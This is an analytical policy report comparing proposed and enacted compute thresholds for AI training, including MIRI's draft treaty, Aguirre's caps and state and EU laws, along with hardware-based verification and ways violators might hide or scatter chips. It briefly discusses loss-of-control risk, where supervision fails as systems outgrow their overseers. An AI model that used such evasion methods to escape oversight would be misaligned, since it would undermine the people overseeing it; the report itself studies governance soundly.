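An inspector can check the first two conditions without knowing what the chips are computing, but this means the definition also covers unrelated work. Three servers with eight H100s each would form a covered cluster if they were in the same building, even if three companies used them for different jobs. This is tolerable because covered clusters only have to accept monitoring. The same definition would be much harsher if it were used to decide which systems had to slow down.

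Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, roughly a sixtieth of the rate at which Aguirre would require reports. The treaty needs such a low figure because its training limits are also far lower than his.

### Limits below existing models

Scher and colleagues set their limits for each training run, as follows:

| Computation in the run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
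| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer's government reports the code, the data and the expected FLOP in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing; the developer may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

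Post-training is any training that follows a model's initial training. The treaty also counts all further training of models that predate it as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, so no treaty could prevent people from running them. The treaty could still prevent large modifications, which is why it sets a separate, lower limit for post-training.

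A limit on each run gives developers a reason to split their training into smaller runs. A company might do five post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, all under the limit. Aguirre's method would add them together. Under the draft treaty, each run would fall into the monitored band, so inspectors could refuse the later ones. Inspectors would also have to watch for distillation, because the treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, which does not clearly include the computation an older model uses to write training data for a new one.

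The prohibition starts at less compute than was used to train models that people already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. In a separate explanation of the thresholds, MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. MIRI does not consider even the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, and it accepts that the treaty would forbid some models that are probably safe.

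MIRI accepts this drawback for several reasons. Its researchers would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but by the time anyone can measure them, it may be too late to contain a dangerous model. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but not what level of prediction would let it automate AI research or do something equally dangerous. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

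The researchers also expected one or two years to pass before any treaty took effect, during which better algorithms would make it possible to train more capable models with 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit set at the current frontier would therefore have allowed capabilities to advance beyond it. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have.

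The comparison with fog is a good argument for caution but not for 10²⁴ FLOP in particular, since it would equally support 10²³ or 10²². MIRI acknowledges that it is gambling that nobody could build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the algorithms that existed before the treaty. It also recognises that higher limits are more practical, because 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000. A reader of MIRI's explanation suggested that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. If so, no limit on computation could be enforced well enough to prevent it.

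The lower threshold has a firmer practical basis. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. The same chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model but would struggle to train a prohibited one.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier proposal, also used the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have prohibited countries from developing, possessing or using any system above that level. OpenAI would have had to switch off GPT-4, which was well above the limit, whereas MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have had to show that they were following appropriate safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits.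 Miotti expected both thresholds to fall as algorithms improved, and wanted countries to review the upper one at least once a year.

The two treaties measure FLOP differently. Computers can store numbers in formats of 32, 16 or 8 bits, among others. Shorter formats are less precise, but a chip can process more numbers per second in them. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this would leave out most of the work in a modern training run, because developers generally use shorter formats. Scher and colleagues count both the actual operations in a run and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and use the higher total, so a developer cannot reduce the total by switching formats.

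### Thresholds in existing law

Several governments have put compute thresholds into law. None of the laws in this table prohibits training a model above its threshold.

| Jurisdiction | Training compute | Status | Main consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union (AI Act) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties apply from 2 August 2025 | The model counts as posing "systemic risk", which brings additional duties |
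| California (SB 53) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Signed 29 September 2025 | Transparency about safety, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Same definition as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Transparency and reporting |
| Illinois (SB 315) | A compute threshold, probably 10²⁶ FLOP | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Risk management, transparency, audits, incident reports |
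| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, along with other criteria | In effect since 22 January 2026 | Risk management and user protection |

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also place a smaller model in the same class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the threshold when advances in algorithms or hardware require it. Computation is therefore a quick way to assign a model to the top capability tier, but regulators can still look at the model itself. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

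According to a California Legislature analysis written before SB 53 was signed, the bill's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower and focused on transparency. New York's legislature first approved a definition that also required computing costs above $100 million, but the final law uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

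Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) confirms that the Illinois law has a compute threshold but does not give the number. It is probably 10²⁶ FLOP, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised. The heaviest duties in Illinois also depend on revenue, and fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

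The decree accompanying South Korea's act sets the threshold at a cumulative total of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that a model must also meet other criteria, including state-of-the-art technology, but mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second. This error can make the law look meaningless, because a rate of 10²⁶ FLOP/s would be a million times Aguirre's rate cap.

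### How the limits compare with actual models

The thresholds in these laws and proposals span a factor of a million. This table sets them beside estimates for models up to 2025.

| Training compute | Law or proposal | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre: cap | None above this level in March 2025 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York, South Korea and probably Illinois: duties | Upper end of Aguirre's early-2025 range for models like GPT, Claude and Gemini |
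| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU: duties; Aguirre: reporting | About 30 models above this level, including GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues, Miotti: prohibition | 50 to 100 models above this level, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B |
| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues: prohibition on post-training | Applies to the additional training only |
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | Models that have so far appeared harmless, in their view |
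| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti: required safeguards | AlphaFold is below this level, at about 2 × 10²⁰ |

The figure for AlphaFold follows from Aguirre's estimate that it took a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. A program can therefore be far better than people at predicting protein shapes without coming near any of these limits. This suits supporters of the limits, who want useful narrow systems to stay legal, but the limits would also not apply to a dangerous narrow system that used as little computation.

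MIRI's *Summary* dates from May 2026, but its count of 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP is based on a 2025 estimate. The table has no estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether any model has passed 10²⁷ FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, 300,000 chips would reach that level in a little over three months. If a developer has already trained a model above it, Aguirre's cap would no longer permit every existing model, and governments adopting the cap would have to withdraw a model from use or raise the limit.

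## Why a fixed compute limit loses its grip on capability

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP will allow more capable models every year, even if nobody has yet trained a model with that much compute. A regulator who limits compute is using it as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Better algorithms make compute a less reliable guide to capability, as do several ways of adding capability outside the main training run. Risk also depends on who has a system and what they have connected it to, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

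### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure also includes gains from better training data. Almost everyone who has studied the question thinks this requirement is falling fast, but the main estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They fitted a scaling law in which each year of progress has the same effect as a larger network and more data. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, so it fell by a factor of roughly 3 each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage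 in which a model learns to predict text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more broadly. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how strongly capability grows with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same score with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta used the same recipe at several sizes within each family. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. However, k is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a yearly factor of 4, and the Llama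 3.1 family gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

We can use the same equation to roughly estimate the effect of a fixed cap. If developers could not increase F, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year through better algorithms and data, compared with 0.55 points a year at the actual frontier. The difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is also about 0.55 points, so a cap would still allow an improvement of that size about every two years if research continued at its present pace.

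Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives much higher figures, based on models from 2023 to 2025 and including some gains made after pre-training. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher plotted the smallest amount of training compute that had reached it so far. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold.

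The rates for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, which suggests that a few unusual models strongly influence the results. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Scher's own best guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A reader who criticised the method still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

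This table shows how long each rate would take to erode a limit.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Time until 10²⁶ FLOP does what 10²⁷ does today | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

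At the highest rate, by the time MIRI's draft treaty came into force, its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could be about as permissive as Aguirre's cap is now.

The highest rates don't apply to every limit, because Scher measured catching up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less computation. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they can often train on the earlier model's answers. If everyone obeyed a cap, there would be no larger model to learn from. The lower rates are therefore a better guide to how long a cap could delay superintelligence, which nobody has built, while the catch-up rates are better for estimating how long a limit could keep new models below the present frontier.

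A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by the research institute Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the best ideas help mainly in large training runs, developers under a cap would gain less from them. This is encouraging for supporters of limits, but the experiments went only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit.

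The same experiments suggest that progress is uneven. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. A cap could therefore seem secure for years and then fail within months of one discovery.

### Capability from outside pre-training

Pre-training used to account for nearly all of a model's training compute. Developers now add a great deal of capability afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

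Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, even though OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. Epoch estimates that new reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

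Both stages of GPT-5's training count towards a training cap, but the model with the larger total was no longer the more capable one. The total also left out the experiments needed to develop the techniques. OpenAI's projected spending on research computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 even though the final run was smaller. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, developers can only do much more of it by increasing the total.

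A model can become more capable by reasoning longer at inference, without extra training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by 10 improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 10⁰·⁷, or roughly 5. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that used 10,000 times its normal inference compute would gain the equivalent of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 powers of ten in pre-training compute. It would perform like a model trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, just below Aguirre's cap.

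The rule only holds within limits. Ord notes that many methods reach a point where more inference does not help, although developers have been raising that point quickly. The gains from more inference are largest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and on tasks that take people a long time.

Heavy inference also uses a lot of computation, so a cap on the inference rate has some effect. A company that could hold a million conversations at Aguirre's rate cap could hold only a hundred if each one used 10,000 times as much computation. The cap would keep the company from offering the stronger system to the public, but might not keep it from using that system on one important problem.

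*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU's AI Act nor the rescinded US executive order addresses inference. Ord considers extending the law to models above 10²⁴ FLOP whose developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. That would cover more of the right models, but regulators would lose the simplicity of a single compute threshold. If they counted the inference itself, a model's legal status would depend on how each customer used it. Checking this could mean monitoring individual queries, which Ansari warns would intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

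Developers can also use inference to produce training data. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search program called the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The two together played much better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict their choices without searching, and repeated the process with the improved network. A language-model developer could similarly let a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train the next model on them. Aguirre's accounting method would include all of this computation, but a rule that counted only the final training run would miss most of it.

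Distillation, in which one model learns from another, causes a similar problem. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Aguirre's rule of counting both models works only if the regulator knows where the data came from, and someone who trains a small model on the answers of another company's model has a strong reason not to disclose it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), like Aguirre, objects that the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines would let developers leave large parts of their work out of the count, including discarded branches.

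Running more copies of a model also adds capability, without changing the model's training compute. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, a hundred copies have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, and five hundred have a 99% chance. The real gain is usually smaller, because someone still has to recognise the correct solution and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Copies can also divide a long project among themselves.

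### From capability to risk

Two systems with the same abilities can pose very different risks. When OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber functions, it reduced the risk to the public without changing the underlying model's abilities or the compute used to train it. Risk can also rise while capability stays the same, for example if someone connects a model to a laboratory's equipment, or if thieves copy its weights and remove its safeguards.

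*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". As Ansari describes her position, more training compute does not reliably mean more risk, so a larger model may be safer than a smaller one. That is plausible for misuse, since a developer may protect its largest model better than a small company protects its own.

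For loss of control, the link from computation to capability is weaker than the link from capability to risk. If supervision fails when a system is far more capable than its overseers, risk should rise with capability even when the developer is careful.

### What computation is still good for

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Regulators can act on it before a model exists, and it is hard to hide at the largest scale because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips.

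A threshold also leaves most developers unaffected. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, finds computation easy to define and measure but doubts that it can be a complete solution in the longer term.

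These are good arguments for using computation as a first filter. If a threshold only triggers a safety review, the developer of a harmless model above it just has some paperwork to do, and regulators can use other tests to find dangerous models below it. A cap has to be more accurate, because it forbids every model above the line and there may be no other protection against dangerous models below it. *The Closing Window* (2026) says training limits are effective only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are not dangerous. Algorithmic progress makes both conditions harder to meet.

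### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. To offset a sixfold annual gain, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁶ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁵ after two. A regulator that assumed threefold progress would set the second-year cap at 1.1 × 10²⁶, four times too high. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability evaluations to adjust the threshold, which would be better than guessing the rate. But the regulator would still learn that the cap was too high only after someone had trained a surprisingly capable model under it.

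Each reduction also brings more developers under the cap and may outlaw models that were legal when their owners trained them. As the permitted runs get smaller, inspectors have to watch smaller groups of chips. *The Closing Window* warns that this makes tracking harder and more intrusive. If a dangerous model eventually needed no more computation than a university laboratory ordinarily uses, a government could enforce the cap only by monitoring every such laboratory.

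Scher and colleagues would instead try to stop algorithms from improving. Their draft treaty would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Monitored training runs could use only approved methods that existed before the treaty, and MIRI explains that inspectors would treat a newer algorithm as a violation of the research ban.

Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but to be effective the ban would have to cover a lot of ordinary computer science. A more efficient network design, a faster training method or a better way of selecting data could each let developers build a more capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would presumably also cover methods for training one model across many small clusters, because they could make compliance harder to verify. Deciding which research to ban would be hard. Google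 researchers first presented the transformer as a way to translate text, for example, and a strict rule would have suppressed it.

The ban would also be hard to enforce by monitoring chips. The largest experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used about 10¹⁸ FLOP each, which one modern chip can do in under an hour. The treaty therefore relies partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. MIRI admits that enforcement would become harder still if AI systems capable of AI research were widely available. Their owners could use them to look for better algorithms, and there would be fewer people to interview.

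The ban would not have to catch every idea to be useful. Many techniques work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers who could not run large tests would struggle to tell which discoveries mattered. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan as a whole would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and risk exposing sensitive information during inspections, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

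Another fix is to add capability triggers, which can bring a model under the rules because of what it can do, regardless of its training compute. The EU already allows this. Such triggers would catch a distilled model or a small one that reasons unusually well, but only after the model exists, and the tests have the same weaknesses that affect capability tiers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI without fixed scores, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad range of tests. This definition keeps up with progress automatically, but it also drops systems as they age, however dangerous they are. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, a model with the same ability in 2028 might no longer count as frontier AI, even though far more people could afford to train it. A relative definition is useful for deciding which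 companies to audit, but a law against particular dangers also needs an absolute one.

Regulators could also regulate large developers instead of classifying models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules that focus on a company's procedures and apply based on, for example, its annual spending on AI research or computation. Such rules suit the way companies now build AI. OpenAI's research spending rose while the final training run of its flagship model shrank, so a spending rule would have kept the company covered when a compute threshold might have missed the model. A spending rule would also cover experiments, distilled models and systems that a company uses only internally.

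Spending is a poor guide to danger in other ways too. A large company that makes only translation software might have to follow rules meant for developers of autonomous agents, while a small company that fine-tuned someone else's powerful model would be exempt. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A fixed amount of money also buys more computation as chips improve. California's vetoed 2024 bill set its threshold at $100 million in training costs, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Each year, a developer could train a far more capable model for that sum without crossing the threshold.

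Rules for developers do not replace a compute limit, because they govern how a company works but leave it free to build a system of any size. A legislature could combine the two by requiring large developers to report their research and test their models, and by keeping a compute limit for the largest runs. It would then need inspectors who could examine developers' research and chips.

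## How a compute limit could be verified and enforced

Inspectors would find chips much easier to examine than research, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and Nvidia designs most AI chips. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory these chips need. However, Scher and colleagues point out that China has the beginnings of its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips.

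Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He argues that once a limit is law, governments could verify compliance with the cooperation of a few large companies. Manufacturers can also build controls into chips, which isn't possible with uranium.

### Controls inside the chip

Phones already have controls of this kind. Many install only software that the manufacturer has approved, and an owner can lock a stolen phone remotely. The controls rely on a secret cryptographic key inside the phone's chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. A valid signature proves which chip sent a message and that nobody has altered it.

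Aguirre calls the organisation that exchanges these messages with the chips a "governor". By default it would be the company that sells them. He describes five functions:

- Location checks establish roughly where a chip is. The chip can then work differently, or not at all, in the wrong place.
- Permitted connections restrict a chip to communicating with other chips on a list, which limits the size of a cluster.
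- Metered use gives the owner a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip needs new permission.
- Speed limits keep a model from running faster than a set rate.
- Attested training produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation behind a model.

To check a chip's location, a station sends it a message and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away, because light travels about 600 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. (Aguirre's formula leaves out the return trip and would give 600 km.) Checks from several stations narrow the location further. Slow cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but to make it seem nearer, the owner would have to extract its signing key and put the key in a device close to the station.

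A list of permitted connections could also limit the rate of computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, 100,000 chips would reach Aguirre's rate cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so a governor could block more than that many from connecting. If the next generation of chips were ten times faster, the maximum would have to fall to 10,000.

Metering suits the cap on total computation. On the earlier assumptions, 100,000 chips take 289 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a governor that granted permission one day at a time could refuse it on any of those days. However, a meter only counts operations, so it can't distinguish training one enormous model from answering customers' questions with an old one. Only the first would break a cap on training, and the governor would need attested training to tell them apart.

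Aguirre suggests that chips could require signatures from a minimum number of authorities, N out of M, instead of permission from a single governor. If the rule is three out of five, any three authorities can grant permission and any three can block it. In general, it takes N authorities to grant permission and M − N + 1 to block it. If the United States and China both had to sign, for example, neither could secretly authorise a forbidden training run, but either could shut down the other's data centres during a trade dispute.

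### Starting with a US pause

In Aguirre's example of how governments could introduce the caps, the US government would first ask companies to pause any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The government would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused.

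Within about a year, US regulators would require companies to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and require chipmakers to build hardware controls into their chips. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote governor.

The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty creating an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Member countries would impose the controls on their own chipmakers and restrict exports of advanced chips to non-members. Eventually the chips would report directly to the agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

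This sequence can start before China agrees to anything, but a pause by one country does not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if China stopped too, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years without global enforcement.

### Starting with a treaty

Scher and colleagues rely much less on the chips and much more on inspectors. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the system day to day.

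Within 120 days, every member country would have to register all its clusters larger than 16 H100s, giving the location, type and number of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the technical body. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

The treaty would also concentrate chips in fewer places. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

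Inside a data centre, inspectors could use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the operator's declared work to check that the declaration was accurate. Connecting chips with slow cables would let them run existing models but not train large new ones, because training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

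A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The Council could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making the country give up chips or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

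These powers are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Council has to approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still monitor the other through its intelligence services and the routine inspections, and a veto would look suspicious. But air strikes are a much less credible threat against a nuclear power than against Iran.

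### Whether existing chips are good enough

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version of his plan. Manufacturers could add many of the controls by updating the chips' software and firmware (the basic software that operates the hardware), although he expects robust controls to require new generations of chips. He cites two precedents: Apple remotely locks stolen devices, and Intel unlocks features on processors that customers already own.

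Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic. Existing chips lack tracking firmware, and owners could decline to install it. Manufacturers could bundle it with important security updates, which would lead many ordinary owners to install it, but not a government running a secret project. Existing chips probably also have security flaws that would let a determined state bypass the controls.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, estimates that less secure but possibly workable controls could be ready within months. Controls that could withstand a competent state, provided it feared getting caught, would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues, who rely on these estimates, knew of no significant progress in late 2025, so they still expected development to take two to five years. They thought engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one to two years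 if governments already knew where the chips were. On those figures, reliable remote enforcement would arrive between about 2028 and 2032.

Aguirre's claim is therefore reasonable for companies that intend to comply. A first version could meter their chips and replace rough estimates with more accurate reports. It wouldn't be enough for a treaty between rivals, because each government would assume that the other could tamper with its chips. The controls would have to withstand laboratories with a state's resources and unlimited access to the hardware, not just the thieves that Apple's lock has to stop. Scher and colleagues campaign for a halt to superintelligence, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem, since it makes their plan more expensive.

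### Hidden and scattered chips

Controls introduced with new chips don't affect chips already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total, so the old chips would remain a concern even if new ones soon provide far more computing power.

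The number of chips a violator has to hide depends on the limit. The detection ratings and the times to 10²⁴ FLOP in this table come from Scher and colleagues, who assume faster, lower-precision operations than this report's earlier examples do. The other figures follow from theirs, assuming 700 watts per chip.

| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
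| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Easy | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | Quite difficult below this size | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Challenging | 2 years | 2,000 years |

Aguirre's training cap is far easier to enforce than the lower limit in the draft treaty, because a violator would need about 32,000 chips to exceed it within a year, compared with 32 for the treaty's limit.

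Satellites can spot the largest sites by their size, heat and power lines. A government could disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, but there are few enough smelters for inspectors to visit them all. Finding smaller sites would take ordinary police work, such as checking sales records, interviewing technicians and setting up fake chip sales to catch smugglers. The draft treaty also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because even a secret state project would need many staff, any of whom could report it.

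Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, authorities would begin monitoring the largest clusters first, starting with those above 10,000 chips on day 1, then those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in the treaty's own text. In the meantime, someone with 99 hidden chips could exceed the training limit in about four months.

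A violator could also spread one training run over many small sites. Suppose a company had a hundred sites with 16 chips each, so that no site was large enough to need monitoring. If the chips worked together perfectly, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, or in about ten weeks at a tenth of that efficiency. This would be illegal, because the treaty treats chips as a single cluster if their owners network them to work together, but inspectors would have to discover the connection.

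Training a large model on scattered chips is hard mainly because the chips have to exchange data much faster than ordinary internet connections allow. Restricting each chip to a list of permitted connections would add another obstacle, but not for smuggled chips that lack this control.

Better algorithms would make both kinds of evasion easier. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a 16-chip threshold would have to drop to about five chips after one year and two after the second. Scher and colleagues warn that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

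### Privacy and control over permission

Aguirre thinks enforcement could protect privacy because the governor would receive only basic data about how the chips were running, with no direct access to the models or their data. Outsiders could inspect the reporting software to confirm this. But basic data may not reveal what a computation is for, and checks that do reveal it tend to be more intrusive. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could examine the code and data for a monitored training run but could not take copies away.

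Military and intelligence data centres are harder still to monitor. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. They concede that the treaty could suffer if countries saw this as unfair. This arrangement would also give a government a reason to put a forbidden project in a military facility.

Whoever grants permission to compute would have considerable power over companies and countries that depend on AI. A government could use that power to favour its allies or close down a critic's business. Aguirre accepts that his system would look a lot like nationalising computation, but he prefers it to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies, which would put the most powerful models themselves under state control.

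Scher and colleagues argue that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but weaker for others, who would see the treaty as creating new powers immediately to prevent a distant concentration of power that might never happen.

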